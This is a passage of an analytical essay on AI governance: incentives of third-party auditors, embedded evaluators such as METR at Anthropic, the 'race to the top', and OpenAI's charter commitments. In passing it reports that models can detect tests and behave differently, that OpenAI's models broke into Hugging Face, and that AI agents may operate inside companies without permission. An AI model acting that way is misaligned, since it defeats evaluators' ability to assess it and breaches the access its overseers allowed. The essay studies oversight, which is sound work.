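Weil describes similar efforts elsewhere. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court without giving it full immunity. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations, which would report to federal overseers. An earlier draft combined audits twice a year with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes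 State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### What a false pass is worth

Suppose a developer drops any auditor that fails it, and the developer's future fees are worth $10 million to the auditor. If the auditor finds a serious fault, reporting it costs the auditor $10 million. A false pass keeps the client but has a one in ten chance of being discovered and penalized. The expected loss from lying is therefore a tenth of the penalty, so the auditor is better off financially reporting the fault only if the penalty exceeds $100 million.

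| Who picks the auditor | Fees lost by failing the developer | Chance that a false pass comes to light | Penalty needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $10 million | 1 in 100 | Over $1 billion |
| The developer | $10 million | 1 in 10 | Over $100 million |
| The developer | $10 million | 1 in 2 | Over $20 million |
| A public body, at random | None | Any | Any |

The top row may be the most realistic for catastrophic risks, because a dangerous model can run for a long time without causing a disaster. Few auditors could pay $1 billion, or even $100 million, so most are judgment-proof, like a developer that causes a disaster.

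The government could instead threaten to revoke the auditor's licence. Suppose the auditor's clients are all worth the same amount, an honest failing report loses one of them, and a false pass has a one in ten chance of losing them all. The threat then deters a false pass only if the auditor has more than ten clients. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, so the threat would be too weak even if one auditor served them all. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market with only two or three developers could hardly support competing regulators. They also argue that a government can watch five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, but this advantage disappears when there are as many regulators as developers.

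An auditor can also cheat by not looking very hard. If a thorough audit costs $2 million more than a superficial one, and re-checks expose half of the superficial ones, the penalty must exceed $4 million to deter auditors from cutting corners. They can save money this way even when a public body picks them, so random assignment works best with re-checks.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A large field experiment in India tested this combination. The state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Factories traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these rules for some factories, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

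Researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 factories in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The other 233 were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the assigned auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

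Auditors in the control group, who worked under the old system, reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the readings they reported were just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest people.

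The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator could close them down. Truthful reports therefore reduced pollution with the help of a public regulator that could punish the factories.

The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, re-checks and bonuses together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also relied on a physical measurement, which a second engineer can repeat at the same chimney and expect a similar number, whereas two experts who examine the same AI model may honestly disagree.

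### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit-rating agencies show what can happen without such safeguards. They grade bonds by how likely they are to be repaid, and the bond's issuer usually chooses and pays the agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled home loans into securities could choose whichever agency offered the best grade. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate, found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. Hadfield and Clark attribute the failure to a lack of oversight, since the law shielded agencies from liability for errors and no government body formally supervised their ratings.

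In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a public board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, a remedy similar to Gujarat's. The final law required a study instead, and the board was never created.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* uses accountants as the model for AI auditors. Accountants face lawsuits and can lose their licences, but these risks have not always kept them honest. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The firm had good reason to be strict because it had thousands of other clients to lose, but the partners who looked after Enron depended on that one client. Andersen approved misleading accounts and took an internal critic off the Enron work after Enron complained. It collapsed in 2002.

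### Who picks, who pays and who can revoke

Weil expects verification organisations for AI to fail the way the rating agencies did. If developers choose their verifier, lenient verifiers will win business even if most try to be honest. Licensing would help only if a public body had the expertise to second-guess the verifiers and the independence to resist powerful companies. Weil argues that a government with such a body would have much less reason to use private verifiers.

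Supporters of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which has certified electrical products for over a century. Weil points out that fire insurers first backed it because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but the arrangement still works because a faulty product would usually hurt their own customers. A faulty frontier AI system would often hurt other people instead, so Weil would make insurers do the checking.

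The Gujarat experiment suggests instead keeping the auditors but no longer letting developers pick and pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. If a fee on all developers funded this body, no evaluator would lose income by failing one of them. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. If only three are qualified, each will soon be assigned to the same developer again, and its staff may hope to work for that developer one day.

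Donations can also free auditors from depending on fees from the companies they check. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments. METR (2026) announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it still needs developers to give it access. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften the report, even if the developer pays it nothing.

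A licence would protect an evaluator only if the law also stopped developers from excluding it. The state would then decide whether the evaluator could continue, so a developer that disliked a report would have to persuade the state to remove the evaluator. Revocation could also make developers choose auditors more carefully. If the state cancelled every certificate issued by an auditor that lost its licence, a developer that chose a lax auditor would risk losing its certificate.

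### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Until recently, most outside testers saw only a finished model shortly before its release. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September 2026 evaluation. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

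Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses a good deal. A model can do damage while the company is still using it internally, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models can sometimes tell they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has begun preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's staff and systems.

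In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting independent evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. He wants the evaluators to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. In October, Anthropic announced that METR had begun this work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

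Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can remove non-public information from a report, but METR can disclose the removal and say whether the missing material mattered to its findings. These terms protect METR's conclusions better than the September arrangement did, although readers may still be unable to check them.

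Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no shares in the developer and not depending on it financially. Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, so its independence is harder to establish than METR's.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot send its supervisors away, Anthropic could end METR's access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to check it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for financial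 auditors. These objections show why METR cannot replace a regulator, but an evaluator without legal authority can still tell the public things that Anthropic would otherwise have kept private.

Legal authority doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed either. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that 31 supervisory warnings were still open when the bank failed. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

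Other developers have given outsiders narrower access. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents might operate inside the companies without permission. OpenAI later let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to Stan, METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the attackers. METR therefore depended on OpenAI, the company it was investigating, for both its budget and its main tool. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledge is voluntary.

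### What METR has reported so far

In May 2026, before its staff began working inside Anthropic, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automating AI research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly designed questions. Anthropic still gave METR more access a few months later, which is some evidence that criticism does not always end the relationship.

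The first major report from inside the company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared in November and examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on it and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

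Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That worry is legitimate, since publishing a lab's best methods could make the race worse, but the redactions mean the public must largely take METR's word. Many readers did, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment led many people to expect faster progress. An evaluator with a good reputation can thus inform the public about facts a developer will not publish.

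METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

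### What an audit can establish

METR's main estimate is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true rate of improvement were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Its calculation from benchmark scores gives 1.9, but other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. More access would not settle such questions, because Anthropic's own researchers are unsure of the answers. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

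Even an honest auditor cannot show that a model is safe if the tests are weak. Suppose 100 models out of 1,000 are dangerous, and the tests catch 60 of those and never fail a safe one. Of the 940 models that pass, 40 are dangerous, so a model that passes has about a 4 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with 10 per cent before testing. If some dangerous models detect the tests and behave safely during them, so that the tests catch only 30, the chance is about 7 per cent.

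Weak tests also make dishonesty harder to punish. In Gujarat, a false reading could be detected because an engineer could measure the smoke again. An AI auditor that passes a dangerous model can say that the evidence was ambiguous, and that may well be true. If this excuse lowers the chance of proving a false pass from one in ten to one in twenty, the penalty needed to keep the auditor honest doubles to $200 million.

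Auditors can answer some narrower questions much more reliably. They can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether its monitoring covers all internal uses of a model, and whether its public reports match its private ones. They could also confirm that rival labs were keeping an agreement, provided that it covered something an outsider could observe, such as a limit on computing power. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". It invited people to help it carry out evaluations, or to support governments and other auditors in running the tests it designed.

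## Competing on safety: Anthropic's "race to the top"

An auditor's bad report does a developer little harm unless staff, customers or journalists care about it. Anthropic has built its strategy on the belief that they do. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly. They hoped to start what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that it can succeed commercially and so pushes its rivals to be more careful too.

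### How a safety practice spreads

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the race to the top mainly through recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice it is known for. When a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic. He reports that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy any safety method that Anthropic publishes.

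In the earlier example of two labs, a careful lab earns 2 against a fast rival, which earns 8. Suppose that people who prefer the careful lab shift g in profits to it from the fast one. Against a careful rival, a lab now earns 8 − g by going fast and 6 by being careful, so being careful pays more if g exceeds 2. Against a fast rival, it earns 2 + g by being careful and 3 by going fast, so being careful pays more if g exceeds 1. If g is above 2, both labs will be careful without any contract. Neither then gains from its reputation, because people no longer have a reason to prefer one to the other.

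But people can reward a careful lab only if they can tell that it is careful. Suppose g would be 5 if everyone could tell which lab was careful. If only 30 per cent can tell, g falls to 1.5, and one lab will still go fast. If only 10 per cent can tell, g falls to 0.5, and both labs will go fast. A fast lab can also publish an impressive policy and skip the tests.

### What recruits know

Recruits can judge a lab better than customers can, because they can question their future colleagues and see the lab from the inside once they join. Some then leave and tell others what they saw. According to Fortune (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years there and at OpenAI, saying that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according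 to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but a lab that needs researchers has to take such a resignation seriously.

Amodei's evidence from recruitment is weaker than it sounds. He names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them, and the candidates pass on their message at his request, as their new chief executive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may cite a practice just to show that they fit Anthropic's culture. If ten people left a rival for better pay but all cited safety, the rival would improve its safety and still lose staff over pay.

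The pressure also depends on how many recruits care about safety. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, but the company now has more than 5,000 staff. A lab that can fill its posts with people who care mostly about pay or interesting work faces less pressure from those who care about safety.

### What customers and rankings reward

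Competition corrects faults that customers notice. *Don't rely on a race to the top* gives the example of untrustworthy behaviour in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This behaviour annoyed users, and both companies wanted to fix it. Once one company finds a solution, the other has to match it.

Customers have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Suppose a filter that blocks help with biological weapons costs $5 per customer a year, and for each customer prevents $1 of expected harm to that customer and $50 to other people. Society gains $46 per customer, but a selfish customer would pay at most $1. The filter may even make the model worse for that customer if it blocks harmless questions about biology. A lab with the filter therefore gains business only if its customers care about strangers and can tell that the filter works.

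Published rankings could help with the second requirement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers using public data and information the companies supply. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66, while SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), DeepSeek and Mistral failed with scores of 0.65 or less. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment through a broader set of tests and more work with outside testers, which is the kind of competition Amodei describes.

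Other companies seem less interested in competing. Although Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral came last and did not promise to do better. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. Either way, a company can ignore its grade if its customers do not read the index.

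### Which parts of Anthropic's safety policy spread

Safety frameworks are a good test of the theory because Anthropic was the first company to publish one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 consisted of if-then promises. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. By March 2026, 11 other companies had one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

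Safety frameworks spread to more companies than the expensive safeguards did. Anthropic says that only some other companies have added filters like its own to guard against biological weapons. When Williams and Freund wrote, no frontier developer except Anthropic had begun to explain in a structured way why it went ahead with a model despite the risks. This is what one would expect if outsiders who care about safety can see that a framework exists but not how well it works.

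*Two Anthropics*, an essay updated in August 2026, notes that shared regulatory pressure could also explain why rival labs' frameworks look alike. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, before any law required one, although the British government had already asked leading developers about their safety policies. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, the month in which 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. Anthropic's example is therefore a reasonable explanation for OpenAI's framework, but its influence on later ones is hard to separate from that of the Seoul promise.

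California, New York and the European Union have since started to require frameworks, and Anthropic and analysts at GovAI both think the voluntary versions influenced those rules. So Anthropic may have changed its slower rivals by giving legislators a model to copy. That would be an achievement, but it required governments to compel companies that had not responded to pressure from recruits and customers.

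### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic also said in its 2023 policy that it would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. A pause is much harder to sell than a filter, because customers get a worse product for as long as it lasts and some researchers may leave for a lab that hasn't paused.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The table shows the main changes, as Williams and Freund describe them.

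| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a dangerous model | Anthropic pauses, with an exception if rivals go ahead without similar safeguards | No promise to pause |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Anthropic's own commitment, with the same exception | A recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic follows if others do or if it has a clear lead |
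| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, it had expected its capability thresholds to produce agreement about the risks, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites the think tank RAND, which judged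 that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The policy also argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the policy's warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A lab that pauses alone is in the same position as the careful lab with a fast rival, except that the public also loses when it falls behind. The argument is sound if the lab that pauses is more careful than those that would overtake it. But every lab can make this argument, and if three labs each believe they are the safest, none will pause.

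The promise to pause also gave Anthropic an incentive not to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could have triggered very costly safeguards, and ambiguous tests left room to say that it had not. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. After an initially negative reaction, they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks.

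Version 3.0 contains a promise that fits the race to the top. If a competitor has more effective safeguards, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at similar cost. Such a promise helps spread a good practice once one lab has adopted it. But if every lab promised only to match the others, they could all keep their promises without improving.

### The reaction to the change

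Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any lab's safety promises. The policy had included an exception for careless rivals from the start, but originally only for an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and did not correct people who believed it. This loss of trust damages the race to the top, because a careful lab cannot win staff or customers by making safety promises if nobody believes them.

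Others concluded that the promises should have become law. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed for such laws earlier. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if Anthropic faces a collective action problem that only strong regulation can solve, it should lobby harder for that regulation.

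In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, of using safety branding to attract investors and staff, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The statement drew more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

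The signatories include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who heads an institute that warns of human extinction from AI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed too. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that believes its own dominance serves the greater good. So the list shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it is weak evidence on whether the company's safeguards are worse than other labs'.

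Anthropic's main answer is that its critics object to the strategy itself. A spokesperson told Nolan, for an article about the split with safety researchers, that the company still aimed to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". In October, Amodei had already answered similar criticism from the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply. He defended the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility and listed choices that had cost Anthropic business, such as strong biological filters, support for California's AI safety law and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

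Anthropic announced the February change to its pledges and published its reasons, so the charge that it weakened them "quietly" does not fit well. Its defence on lobbying is weaker. A draft federal bill that leaked in October would have overridden significant parts of state law on AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, explained that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, and wrote in November that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

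The statement singles out Anthropic, which has the highest grade in the safety index, because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". If the accusation is right, the criticism punishes false advertising, as a market for safety should. But criticism aimed mainly at broken promises also rewards rivals for making none, since a lab that never promised a pause can't be accused of breaking that promise.

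### What happened when the Pentagon penalised a restriction

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, in July 2025. It relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to require AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

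The department did more than take its business elsewhere. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in its systems a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon either. After the courts ruled, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

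Anthropic challenged the department in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a security risk covered by a 2018 law on government purchasing. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

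Some consumers rewarded the refusal, and in the following days Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, as Axios noted in March. Consumers can easily see and understand a public quarrel with the Pentagon, unlike a filter against biological weapons. But many downloads are free. Anthropic would need about 830,000 extra subscribers paying $20 a month for a year to bring in $200 million, and that would not cover any business lost among defence contractors.

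The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. If every leading lab had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the department would have had to accept them or use weaker models. Because it had several willing suppliers, it could punish one lab with little loss to itself, and any other lab that adopted the limits could expect the same treatment.

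Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence that it will sometimes give up revenue for a principle, because a company that only wanted a safe image could have gotten one more easily. But a race to the top works only if rivals gain by following the leader's example, and here they gained by not doing so. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its views on safety may bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

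### Leading the field also speeds it up

Amodei acknowledges that staying ahead lets a company do more to raise its rivals' safety standards but also accelerates AI development. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, although he now wants the whole industry to slow down.

Whether the strategy helps depends on how much Anthropic improves safety and how much it shortens the time available for safety research. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20 per cent without Anthropic. By leading, the company raises safety standards enough to cut the risk by 5 percentage points, but it also causes dangerous models to arrive a year sooner, and each lost year of safety research adds 4 points. The risk falls to 19 per cent. If a lost year adds 6 points instead, the risk rises to 21 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, so Anthropic's record of sacrifices cannot show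 whether the strategy reduces the risk.

A close follower might do better than the leader. If each lost year adds 4 points to the risk, and Anthropic in second place cut the risk by 3 points while bringing dangerous models forward by only three months, the risk would be 18 per cent. Amodei agrees that the race to the top still works to some extent when a company is behind. Calvin's criticisms include a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better too.

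Mowshowitz objects that the standard Anthropic sets is itself "woefully inadequate", so other labs copy both its speed and its insufficient precautions. In the example, if those precautions cut the risk by only 1 point instead of 5, Anthropic's lead would raise the risk to 23 per cent. Amodei believes that careful engineering and good decisions can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that they will be enough for much more capable ones. They therefore disagree mainly about how hard it is to make such systems safe, which competition between labs cannot show in advance.

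Commercial competition also limits how high the standard can rise. Anthropic can raise its rivals' safety standards only to the level it practises itself, and it can practise only what lets it keep its lead. It says that its current safeguards came at a reasonable cost but that later ones may not.

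## Company charters, profit limits and shareholders

A lab that expects commercial pressure to grow can try to bind itself in advance by writing limits into its charter, capping what investors earn or letting outsiders choose its directors. Such promises last only if somebody has the right to enforce them and still wants to when keeping them becomes expensive. OpenAI made four such promises in its early years. Two depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work better than people.

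| Promise | Trigger | Who could enforce it | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it | The rival is close to building AGI first | Only OpenAI | Missing from OpenAI's newer principles |
| Cap investors' returns | Payouts reach a set multiple of the investment | The non-profit and state attorneys general | Abolished in 2025 |
| Keep a non-profit in control | None, as it always applies | The non-profit's board and state attorneys general | Kept, with conditions |
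| End Microsoft's rights to new technology at AGI | OpenAI's board declares AGI | OpenAI and Microsoft | Largely bargained away |

### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would settle the details case by case.

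OpenAI alone would judge how close a rival was and whether the rival cared enough about safety. Nobody outside the company had a right to sue. A lab that is confident in its own chances, or distrusts its rivals' values, can always conclude that the clause does not apply.

The idea makes economic sense because a lab that joins the leader ends the race. In the earlier example, two fast labs earn 3 each, while a single careful owner of both earns 12. Both sides would gain if the leader paid the other lab between 3 and 9 to stop. But the charter mentions no payment, so OpenAI's investors would bear the whole cost of keeping the promise.

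The 2025 restructuring did not change the clause. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omitted it, according to Euronews (2026), although the charter on its website still contained the clause in June.

### The cap on investors' returns

When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above the caps would go to the non-profit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that the company did not want an incentive to capture value without limit and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

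Suppose a lab can earn $1 trillion by being cautious, or take a gamble with an even chance of earning $3 trillion or nothing. Without a cap on their returns, investors prefer the gamble, which is worth $1.5 trillion on average. If they can receive at most $1 trillion, the gamble is worth only $0.5 trillion to them, so they prefer caution.

OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Investors received ordinary shares, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company. The foundation will get more shares if the share price is over ten times higher after 15 years.

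If the caps had added up to $1 trillion and the company eventually paid out $800 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old rules, whereas a 26 per cent stake would bring it $208 billion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion under the old rules but would get $1.3 trillion from its stake, before any extra shares. The non-profit therefore gained in ordinary outcomes and lost in the extreme ones for which OpenAI had designed the cap.

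New investors had a strong bargaining position. SoftBank, for example, made part of its planned 2025 investment conditional on the restructuring. A company that needs more money each year must in effect renegotiate its profit limit with every new investor.

### Control by a non-profit

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not run a lab whose staff were threatening to move to Microsoft.

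OpenAI found state officials harder to resist. A charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose, and an attorney general can go to court to protect them. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring under which its non-profit would lose control. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it has its headquarters.

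The two officials let the restructuring go ahead in October on several conditions. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model. The Foundation and the company may share most of their directors, but within a year at least two Foundation directors had to be off the company's board.

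These conditions are stricter than any that OpenAI's investors or customers obtained, but they could change. One expert told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The mission that the Foundation protects is also brief. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI eventually dropped the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 2024 version is a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. A director could cite that sentence to support either a delay or a faster release.

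Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, and in May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

### The terms with Microsoft

Microsoft invested in OpenAI from 2019 in return for a licence to its technology. The licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. The exclusion was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the non-profit's control. It also gave the two companies opposite interests in how to define AGI. The Information reported in 2024 that they had linked the definition to about $100 billion in profits.

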